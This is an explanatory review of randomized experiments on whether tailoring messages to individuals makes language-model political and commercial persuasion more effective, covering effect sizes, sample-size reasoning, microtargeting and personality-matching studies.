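# How much personalization adds to persuasion by language models

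## What does it mean for personalization to add persuasive power?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people think about a political question with a short written argument or a few minutes of conversation. Since 2023, researchers have run randomized experiments to measure how large the change is and what produces it. One suspected cause is personalization, which means giving a model information about a person so that it can fit its arguments to them. Concern about personalized persuasion predates language models. Political campaigns have long practised microtargeting, choosing messages by recorded attributes such as age, party or personality, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made the practice notorious when it used Facebook data to aim advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. A language model can cheaply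 write a new message for every voter, but these messages may not work better than one good message sent to everybody.

Suppose two copies of the same model each try to persuade a reader that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. One copy is told only the policy. The other is also told that she is 58, votes Conservative, and opposes the policy because her heating bill has already doubled. Researchers can't measure how much further the second copy moves her, because she can't read both messages with a fresh mind, but they can measure the average difference across a large group of readers.

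### The standard experiment

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed the usual procedure on an unusually large scale, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated one policy from 0 to 100 on three questions: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored) and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words. The researchers then assigned participants to groups at random. Most had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them to support the policy, while a control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, cats or working from home. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again.

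The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, after treatment, between the people who received the persuasion and the control group that did not. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0 to 100 opinion scale. If the treated group ends at an average of 68 and the control group at 60, the effect is 8 pp. Everyone could have moved by eight points, or one person in ten by eighty, so an 8 pp effect does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

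Some researchers use no control group and instead measure how far each person's belief moves. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rate their belief in a proposition from 0 to 100. The model argues for the proposition if the rating is 50 or lower and against it otherwise, and the score is how far the rating then moves in the direction the model argued for. Somebody who starts at 30 and ends at 42 scores +12. Participants also rate their belief after every message, so the researchers can see at which turn it moved. But the score can overstate persuasion, because people who answer the same question twice tend to drift slightly towards the middle of the scale anyway. The model always argues against the side on which a person starts, so this drift adds to the score. In an experiment with a control group, the controls drift too,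 so subtracting their change removes the drift from the result.

Every estimate also depends on which people were assigned to each group by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval around it. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 of every 100 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Durability is the share of the effect that remains when researchers measure opinion again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with some participants after a month. In two sets of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the initial effects of 8.80 and 8.99 pp had fallen to 3.17 pp (36%) and 3.75 pp (42%). If an advantage from personalization fades at the same rate, one extra point at first would shrink to about 0.4 of a point after a month.

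### Four kinds of personalization

The oldest kind of personalization supplies the model with a list of the reader's attributes. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected ten attributes from each American participant: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They began their prompt to GPT-4 with "Person X has the following attributes", listed between one and nine of these, and asked for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade person X. They always instructed the model not to mention the details openly, so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

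Researchers disagree about which attributes matter. The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that "simple sociodemographics" are poor material for personalization, and that a model with rich psychological data, such as personality traits, should do better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) responded in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race, age and gender play a large part in shaping political attitudes, and that campaigns have this data but rarely have data on personality. The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, namely which data might work best and which data a campaign can get.

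A model can also receive the person's opinions and reasons. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues added the participant's starting score and written explanation to the model's prompt. This information is closer to what a persuader needs, because a 58-year-old Conservative might oppose net zero for any of a dozen reasons, and her own sentence about her heating bill identifies the one that matters to her. In the later studies, they added nine more facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

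A model can adapt to a person during a conversation without being given data about her in advance. Her replies reveal what she believes and what bothers her, and the model can take account of this in its next reply. One of the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, deep canvassing, directs the model to draw out the person's views before it argues, and they used it with and without supplied data. A "generic" or non-personalized conversation can therefore still be tailored a good deal to the person. In that case, the experimenters measure how much having the information in advance adds to what the person reveals while talking. A static message, a single text that the recipient reads and cannot answer, gives a cleaner test of supplied data because the model can't learn about the recipient from her replies.

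The fourth kind is memory of earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already store information about a user's background and tailor their answers to it (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). Few experiments have tested this kind of personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies used one-off encounters, often with a single static message, and that only one explicitly included personalization of any kind. A first conversation lasting nine minutes is weak evidence of how persuasive an assistant would be with two years of a user's questions stored.

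A language model can also use information about a person to choose different arguments, or only to present the same arguments differently. Yazan and colleagues used the same pre-written arguments for everybody, and the personalized version of their assistant explained them with analogies and terms from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. If that kind of tailoring doesn't add persuasive power, choosing different arguments for different people still might.

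### What the personalized message has to beat

Hackenburg and Margetts divided 8,587 people among four groups. One read no message, one read a generic message, one read a message that GPT-4 had fitted to their real attributes, and one read a mismatched message, which GPT-4 had fitted to attributes that were not theirs. Averaged over four political issues, the three kinds of message had these effects relative to the control group:

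| Message | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Mismatched | 3.12 pp |
| Personalized | 4.83 pp |
| Generic | 6.20 pp |

In this table, personalized AI messages shift political opinion by nearly five points relative to a control group. That difference measures the effect of the whole message, so it doesn't show how much personalization adds.

The personalized message did 1.71 pp better than the mismatched one, though a gap of that size could easily be chance (P = 0.152). Both messages are tailored, so a difference between them must come from tailoring to the right person. But a mismatched message can be worse than no tailoring at all, so the personalized message may do better only because it avoids the harm of a mismatch. Here the mismatched message did about half as well as the generic one, and chance is an unlikely explanation (P = 0.016). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports the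 same pattern in two experiments on charity appeals with money at stake. Falsely personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one.

On one of the four issues, support for NATO, whether personalization helped depends on which message it is compared with. The personalized message moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points, the mismatched one by 0.96 and the generic one by 8.37. The personalized message was therefore 4.7 points more persuasive than the mismatched one, but 2.8 points less persuasive than the generic one.

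Studies also often compare models with human opponents. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and the opponent either had personal data about them or didn't. GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than the humans. Without the data it was also more persuasive, but not by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.31). Only a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4 can show whether the data made the difference, because a significant result and a non-significant one may be close together.

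The marginal value of personalization is the persuasive effect of a personalized treatment minus that of the best available generic one. In the table above it is 4.83 minus 6.20, or −1.37 pp, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.226). The generic message has to be the best available because comparison with a weak one would exaggerate the benefit of personalization. To avoid this, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions in both cases: act as an expert in political persuasion, choose arguments, tone and style strategically, and write about 200 words. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also used a generic message as the baseline, and found neither microtargeted messages nor interactive ones clearly more persuasive.

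### Opinions, impressions and actions

Asking people how convincing a message is is easier than measuring whether it changed their minds, but the two measures can disagree. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants who would find the message they read compelling. Readers of personalized messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. Personalization therefore made the messages seem slightly more persuasive to people like the reader, but it did not make them change opinions more than generic messages did.

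Part of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing the two outcomes. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts said one of the strengths of their design was that it measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them. One of those studies was *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which looked at political advertisements fitted to the reader's personality.

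An effect on perceptions or attitudes may not carry over to behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change separately for this reason, describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they decided to give. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports a case in which simulations of users predicted that personalized chatbots would promote environmentally friendly behaviour much more than non-personalized ones, but real participants showed no significant difference.

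Yazan and colleagues measured both an attitude and a decision in one experiment. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier, then talked with one of four versions of an assistant that argued against the experts. The plain version, with no tailoring or display of warmth, shifted people's confidence in the experts' evaluation the most. But the decisions showed no detectable difference between versions. In every group, most of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

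### How many people it takes

The persuasive effect that personalization adds is a small difference between two larger effects, so a study needs a great many people to detect it. The following illustrative calculation rests on three assumptions.

The first is the residual spread, the standard deviation of people's final opinions once the analysis has allowed for their starting opinions. Take 17 points, which is realistic: the standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues report for personalization imply a spread of roughly 15 to 18. The second is a 5% test, meaning that the researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists. The third is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then

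n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 pp | about 180 |
| 3 pp | about 500 |
| 1 pp | about 4,500 |
| 0.43 pp | about 24,500 |

The last row is the average gain from personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated by pooling their studies. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because the difference is squared in the formula.

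The required sample size also grows with the square of the spread, so it is worth reducing the spread by asking people's opinion at the start. With a spread of 25 points instead of 17, detecting a difference of 1 pp would take about 9,800 people in each group. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinion only after the message, and randomly assigned roughly 1,400 people to the generic group and 5,500 to the personalized one. Their gap of −1.37 pp and its P value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8. That is good evidence against a two-point gain from personalizing the messages GPT-4 wrote in 2023, but it doesn't rule out a gain of half a point.

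Many experiments are much smaller. With 200 people in each group and the same spread of 17, the interval extends about 3.3 points either side of the estimate, and the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 pp is about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A null result from a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence about whether personalization helps. A positive result from a study of that size also calls for caution, because the estimate must exceed 3.3 points to reach significance, nearly eight times the true gain in this example.

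## Do different people need different arguments?

Personalization can help only if people differ in which argument persuades them most. Suppose a campaign has two arguments for net zero, one about cheaper energy in the long run and one about independence from imported gas. If the gas argument works better on both Conservative and Labour voters, the campaign should send it to everybody, and knowing how somebody votes doesn't help. Knowing this would help if the gas argument worked better on one group and the cheaper-energy argument worked better on the other.

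### The most that matching can add

Let t(m, x) be the persuasive effect of message m on a person of type x. A type could be a party, an age group or a full psychological profile. A persuader who knows everyone's type can pick the best message for each person, while a persuader who knows nothing has to pick the message with the best average. The gain from knowing is

gain = E[max over m of t(m, X)] − max over m of E[t(m, X)]

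where X is the type of a randomly chosen person and E is the average over the population. The first term takes the best message for each person and then averages the effects. The second averages each message over everybody and then takes the best one.

Here is an example with two groups of equal size:

| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 pp | 4 pp | 5 pp |
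| B | 3 pp | 6 pp | 4.5 pp |

The best single message is A, which moves people by 5 pp on average. Perfect targeting sends A to group 1 and B to group 2 and moves everybody by 6 pp, 1 pp more than sending everybody A. Choosing a message at random for each person would move people by 4.75 pp on average, and giving everybody the wrong message would move them by 3.5 pp. Comparing perfect targeting with random messages would therefore show an advantage of 1.25 pp, and comparing it with mismatched messages would show 2.5 pp, although personalization adds only 1 pp to what the best single message achieves.

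Real persuaders also misjudge people. Suppose the persuader misclassifies each person with probability q. A misclassified member of group 1 gets B and moves 3 points less, and a misclassified member of group 2 gets A and moves 2 points less. Each mistake loses 2.5 points on average, so targeting gives 6 − 2.5q. At q = 0.2, targeting loses half of its advantage over sending A to everybody. At q = 0.4, both give 5 pp, and above that targeting does worse.

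Personalizing arguments helps only if different arguments work best for different people. If argument A moves two groups by 9 and 1 points and argument B moves them by 7 and 0, group 1 is far easier to persuade, but A works better in both groups. Choosing an argument for each group then adds nothing, however much the persuader knows about them. A campaign might still use the data to decide whom to contact. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023), a review of the field, excludes that practice from its definition of targeting because everyone contacted gets the same message.

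The gain from personalization also depends on which messages the persuader can choose from. Most research before language models used a fixed set of advertisements or articles written by people. A model that writes a new message for every reader has a much larger set, but it still has to predict which message suits each reader.

### Do opposing groups move in parallel?

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, drew on many randomized experiments to argue that people from opposing groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one of them, he and two colleagues gave people a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing a 14.5% flat tax. Democrats started out much more hostile to the tax than Republicans, but the article moved both parties towards it. Among 860 people recruited through an online labour market, it raised support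 on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats.

The strong form of the parallel hypothesis is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, in which case personalization would gain nothing. Coppock regards this form as trivially easy to refute, since a large enough experiment will detect some difference between groups. The weak form is that information doesn't backfire, meaning that it doesn't persuade one group while pushing another the opposite way. Personalization can still help under the weak form. For example, both messages in the table above persuade both groups, but matching messages to groups is 20% more effective than using message A alone.

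The flat tax experiment also doesn't show whether different people need different arguments, because it tested only one article. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, but personalization would have helped only if another argument for the flat tax would have worked better on Democrats than Paul's did.

Coppock limits his claim to facts and arguments, and excludes what he calls group cues, messages about who supports what. If voters learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. A campaign can gain by showing such a message to one group and keeping it from the other. Druckman describes several examples. Flores and Coppock found that Spanish-language advertisements raised support for candidates among bilingual voters and lowered it among voters who spoke only English. Hersh and Schaffner found that appeals to groups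 such as Latinos or born-again Christians barely persuaded members of the group but put off people outside it. In such cases, much of the value of targeting comes from not showing the message to people it would alienate.

Election advertising seems to affect different groups of voters by similar amounts. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents were too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats did respond more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but a campaign can't use this difference because it argues for only one side. The researchers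 concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting. They did not measure personality or moral values, so their experiments don't show whether matching advertisements to those traits would help.

They also used their own data to show how publication bias could create a false impression that different people need different messages. Only four of the 59 estimated effects on favourability were statistically significant, one large and positive and three negative. If journals had published only those four, theorists might have tried to explain the differences by the content of the advertisements or the kind of people who saw them. The full set looks like small, similar effects with random noise around them.

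Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, avoided publication bias by analysing a complete archive of 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the technology company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments included 617 video advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. After removing the variation due to chance, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect. Advertisements that are 50% more persuasive than average are therefore common.

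Neither theory nor experience helped much to predict which advertisements would do well. The researchers coded features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Only an advertisement's "pushiness" predicted effectiveness consistently across elections, and it did so for favourability but not vote choice.

When advertisements differ like this, campaigns can gain by testing them, and the tests require no data on individual voters. If true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average, the best of five advertisements will typically be nearly 60% more persuasive than the average one. A campaign that could measure the effects perfectly would find the best one and show it to everyone. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign, with realistic errors in the tests, and found that it should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on testing.

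Their results were broadly similar for men and women and across parties, although independents moved somewhat more than partisans. We would expect this similarity if the same advertisements worked best in every group, but it doesn't prove that they did, because two groups can have the same average effect and the same spread of effects while ranking the advertisements differently.

### Tests that matched advertisements to viewers

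In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether matching messages to people persuades more than using the best single message for everyone. In 2022 they showed video advertisements to more than 23,000 Americans. Some videos supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and others opposed a universal basic income. Each participant in a treatment group watched one video, while the control group received only basic information about the policy. They then trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which video would work best on a person, based on characteristics such as age, gender, party and moral values.

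In the second phase, the researchers assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group or to one of three strategies: a random video, the video that had done best overall in the first phase, or the video the model picked for that person. Using new people was important because the winner of a noisy test usually did well partly by luck, and picking a separate winner for each kind of person creates more chances for a lucky result to look like a good match.

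Averaged over the two policies, the targeted videos were about 70% more persuasive than the best single video. Druckman reports that they were 200% more persuasive than a randomly chosen one. If the random video's effect counts as 1, testing to find the best single video therefore raised the effect to about 1.8 without any personal data, and targeting raised it to about 3. These relative gains can be small in absolute terms. If the best single video moves opinion by 2 pp, a 70% gain adds 1.4 pp.

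The advantage differed a good deal between the two policies. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single video, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a law firm's summary of the research, so the gain on basic income must have been below the 70% average. In another experiment, the researchers used videos on several issues, so that the campaign could raise different issues with different people. Targeting still clearly beat videos chosen without testing, but it did no better than showing everybody one well-tested video. The results are good evidence both that matching can help and that it sometimes adds nothing.

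The researchers also varied how many of each person's characteristics the model used, from one to four. Matching on one, such as party, worked as well as matching on several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," by which he meant that using more characteristics was no better than simple targeting.

Characteristics other than party may hardly affect which argument works best, or the model may have had too little data to learn how they matter. Suppose 500 people watch a video, and the analyst divides them by three party groups, three age bands and two genders. The 18 resulting groups contain about 28 people each. If opinions have a standard deviation of 17 points, the standard error of each group's average is about 3.2 pp, which is larger than most of the differences between videos that the model needs to detect. Machine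 learning reduces this problem by sharing information between similar groups, but can't remove it. The experiment therefore shows what a campaign could achieve with 23,000 test participants, which may be less than it could achieve with perfect knowledge of t(m, x).

Most campaigns would struggle to collect more data than that. Rand told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook can see who bought one and keep improving its targeting. A political campaign rarely finds out whose opinion or vote it changed.

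Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar design six days before the 2020 US presidential election. He took five real Trump campaign advertisements attacking Joe Biden, on subjects including gun rights, veterans and the business dealings of Biden's son Hunter. He chose ones that clearly addressed different audiences and avoided any that seemed likely to beat the others overall, which made conditions favourable for targeting. A first group of 1,416 people each watched a random advertisement, and a model used their answers and nine personal characteristics to choose advertisements for a second group of 845.

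Targeting made no detectable difference in the whole sample, among Democrats, or among Republicans. The exception was 586 voters who identified with neither party and had not yet voted. Among them, targeting raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. These are changes in shares of people, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 opinion scale.

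Those were the only two significant results among nine comparisons, which covered three party groups and three outcomes. The evidence for an effect on voting intention was also weaker in a different statistical model (P = 0.08). Jacobs-Harukawa had planned to examine the party groups separately, and there are good reasons to expect uncommitted voters to be more persuadable. The finding therefore deserves more weight than one from a search through arbitrary subgroups, but it still needs replication.

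His comparison was also with random advertisements, not with the best single one. He tried to separate the benefit of better matching from the benefit of showing strong advertisements more often, and attributed 98% of the effect on these uncommitted voters to better matching. That doesn't show how much better targeting would do than the best single advertisement. In the earlier example with messages A and B, perfect targeting sends each message to half of the people, just as random allocation does. The same method would therefore attribute the whole 1.25 pp advantage over random allocation to matching, even though sending A to everybody would gain 0.25 pp of that without any personal data.

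### Matching messages to personality

Many researchers are more confident about targeting than these results suggest. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) calls targeting's persuasive benefits "well-established". *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* acknowledges the dispute over whether groups respond differently to the same message, but reports that most scholars agree microtargeting is persuasive.

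They argue that party and age are crude categories, and that arguments work better when they fit a person's values or motives. Druckman reviews several experiments that test this idea. Feinberg and Willer made conservatives more supportive of environmental legislation by presenting pollution as a threat to purity. Campbell and Kay found that Republicans expressed more certainty that humans cause climate change when the proposed solution relied on free markets instead of regulation. Luttig and Lavine sorted people by whether they cared more about avoiding losses or making gains, and found that policy messages with the matching emphasis were more persuasive, particularly for less educated people.

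Severson and Coleman tried a religious argument and one about economic efficiency, but neither made conservatives more supportive of climate policy. Even if a message about purity works best for conservatives, it might also work best for liberals, in which case a campaign could use it for everybody. To show a gain from personalization, an experiment has to find that different messages work best for different groups.

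Public fear of psychological targeting owes much to Cambridge Analytica, but the scientific case for it rests largely on *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. In three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, the researchers used the pages people had liked on Facebook to find audiences high or low in extraversion or in openness to experience, and wrote advertisements to suit each audience. Matched advertisements attracted up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

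These experiments measured what people did on a real platform, and purchases are stronger evidence than survey answers. But a large percentage increase can be a small absolute change. If one viewer in 10,000 normally buys the product, a 50% increase means that about one in 6,700 does. The purchase figure also comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones. In the example with messages A and B, perfectly matched messages are 71% more persuasive than mismatched ones, but only 20% more persuasive than A alone.

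*Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that the results also depend on how accurately Facebook likes reveal personality, since misclassified people receive the wrong advertisement. It adds that Matz and her colleagues never claimed every individual can be targeted successfully.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more serious objection in a 2018 response, where they argued that the experiments lacked proper random assignment. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform's algorithm selects which members of that audience see each advertisement, favouring people who seem likely to respond. Suppose an advertiser targets introverts with two advertisements. The algorithm might deliver the matched one to keen online shoppers and the mismatched one to people who seldom buy anything. The matched advertisement would then sell more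 even if its wording made no difference.

Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their findings. Their reply has some merit. If the algorithm had only found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement would have sold more among both introverts and extraverts. To produce the same pattern as matching, the algorithm would have to find better customers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts. It could do so if it optimized delivery separately for each audience, and only Facebook can see in detail how it chose the viewers. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning which advertisement each person sees, as Tappin and his colleagues did.

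## Does knowing who the reader is make a written message more persuasive?

In 2024, researchers seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether language models write more persuasive messages when they tailor them to the reader. Psychologists who matched messages to readers' personalities reported an advantage, but Hackenburg and Margetts, who gave GPT-4 demographic and political data, found none.

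### Two answers in 2024

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven studies with a total of 1,788 people. Matz had previously led the Facebook experiments on psychological targeting, and these studies tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT could take over writing the messages. The researchers used short prompts, such as asking for an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is reserved and quiet" to reach introverts.

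In the first study, 120 people read pairs of advertisements, one written for people high in a personality trait and the other for people low in it, and marked on an 11-point scale which was more effective. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advertisement written for extraverts. The standardized effect was 0.40, so someone one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards that advertisement. Openness to experience and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had none. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the effect fell from 0.40 to 0.29 for extraversion and from 0.36 to 0.16 for openness.

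Matching worked less consistently on other subjects. Advertisements for Nike trainers appealed more to readers when matched to their openness or extraversion, but not when matched to their conscientiousness or agreeableness. Appeals for climate action worked better when matched to a reader's concern for loyalty, fairness or authority, but not when matched to a concern for purity or care. Matching messages about exercise to readers' focus on gains or on avoiding losses had no significant effect.

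A scale that runs from the introverts' advertisement to the extraverts' doesn't compare either one with a generic advertisement. If extraverts prefer the version made for them, that version may be unusually good, or the introverts' version may put them off.

In one study by Matz and colleagues, 192 people saw four iPhone advertisements and said how much they would pay for the phone in each. People one standard deviation more extraverted than others offered $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. But people who see several versions can compare them, which real readers rarely do. In a later preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one version on each topic. They still rated matching messages as more effective, with standardized effects of 0.25 for the iPhone and 0.23 for climate speeches. The effects on how much they would pay or donate were 0.04 and 0.08, and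 neither was statistically significant.

Only the last of the seven studies compared personalized messages with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements suited to their most pronounced trait. For each person, the comparison was one of five generic advertisements for the same product, generated from prompts such as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker". Matz and colleagues count this study as further evidence for personalization. The comparison was fair in that both kinds of prompt were equally bare, but nobody had tested the generic advertisements to find a strong one. The researchers had also tried giving ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT listed the traits one after another instead of combining them.

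Simchon and colleagues tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match one trait of the reader, openness. They used a language model to score how strongly ten real Facebook advertisements from the UK would appeal to open people, then asked 440 people, and later another 804, to rate how persuasive the advertisements were. They measured fit as the distance between the reader's openness and the advertisement's score, both in standard deviations. An advertisement one standard deviation above average is at distance zero from an equally open reader and distance two from a reader one standard deviation below average. Closer matches earned higher ratings, even after the analysis allowed for some advertisements being better and some readers being more generous. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that Simchon's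 group also found that political advertisements ChatGPT had written to suit a reader's openness were rated higher than ones that clashed with it.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinion and included a generic message. The generic message did better by 1.37 pp on average, but results differed widely between issues, and personalization did not significantly help on any of them. On sanctions against China, the generic message moved opinion by 11.94 pp and the personalized one by 7.29 pp (P < 0.001). The personalized message also did significantly worse on NATO. It did better on digital privacy, by 8.02 pp to 6.37 pp, but chance could easily explain the gap. On renewable energy, no message had a detectable effect, perhaps because most people already supported it.

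More data about the reader made little difference. Each extra attribute in the prompt added an estimated 0.13 percentage points (P = 0.20), so going from one attribute to nine would add about one point. No single attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 or over changed their views more than younger people after reading personalized messages, but they may be easier to persuade in general.

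Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations:

- The best arguments may concern the issue and not the audience, so that the same case works on most people.
- GPT-4 may misjudge what groups believe. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, none of nine models accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups.
- Training on human feedback may push a model towards the commonest view in each group, so that it writes to a stereotype. A Democrat who differs from the typical Democrat might find the result off-putting.

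Better models or better data should make personalization work if one of the last two explanations is right, but won't help much if the first is. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their null result wasn't conclusive, and repeated that it might be a lower bound on what models can do. But a better model will also write better generic messages, so the gap between personalized and generic messages may not change.

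The two sides' findings are compatible. Matz and Simchon relied mainly on ratings, and Hackenburg and Margetts's personalized messages also had a slight advantage on ratings. The type of data still differed, since Hackenburg and Margetts supplied no personality traits. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the difference in results. GPT-4 had instructions to hide the tailoring, but Matz and colleagues found that matching worked about as well when they told people about it, and Carrella and colleagues found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of targeted political advertisements.

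### Four ways to change a mind

Argyle and colleagues compared a personalized message and two kinds of conversation with a single generic message. In May 2024 they ran two preregistered experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 Americans) and one on how much say teachers' personal views should have in the classroom (1,819). The samples had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Participants answered three questions about the policy, and GPT-4 then argued against whatever side they had taken, using one of four strategies:

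- a generic message with strong arguments
- a microtargeted message, which drew on demographic and political information from the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from counselling in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change

Two control groups received no persuasion. Afterwards everyone answered the policy questions again and said whether they would vote for a candidate who took GPT-4's side.

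The strategies test two theories. According to the first, a message persuades better when it fits the recipient's traits and beliefs. According to the second, the elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument, as they might when they have to answer it. Argyle and colleagues therefore predicted that the generic message would persuade least, the microtargeted message more, the direct conversation more still, and the motivational interview most.

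The results did not follow this order. The generic message, the microtargeted message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The strategies typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and support for a like-minded candidate rose by about as much.

The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences between strategies larger than about 1.5 percentage points. They would have detected an effect as large as advocates of personalization expect, but could have missed a gain of half a point. When they divided people by initial opinion, some groups were easier to persuade than others, but the four strategies generally worked about equally well within each group. This is consistent with people differing in how persuadable they are but not much in which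 approach persuades them.

An analysis of the texts suggests why microtargeting added so little. The researchers converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. The generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 had evidently written them differently. But when the researchers reduced each text to one sentence stating its main argument, the clusters overlapped almost completely. GPT-4 had used the personal data mostly to present the same arguments differently. Argyle and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it lets them test customization without changing the quality of the arguments. But it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about a persuader who picks a different argument for each reader.

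The conversations were short too, and Argyle and colleagues warn that longer or repeated ones might work better. They also suggest that background information harder to obtain than the traits they used could matter more.

Changing people's opinions did little to change how they saw those who disagreed with them on the issue. Participants rated how reasonable and worthy of respect they found these people. The ratings rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about education, in which GPT-4 often argued for tolerance.

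### What readers do

Newer experiments have measured behaviour, which is harder to change than a rating. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, published in April 2026, 658 Americans in one experiment and 642 in another each read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for someone of the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one written for a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would also see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

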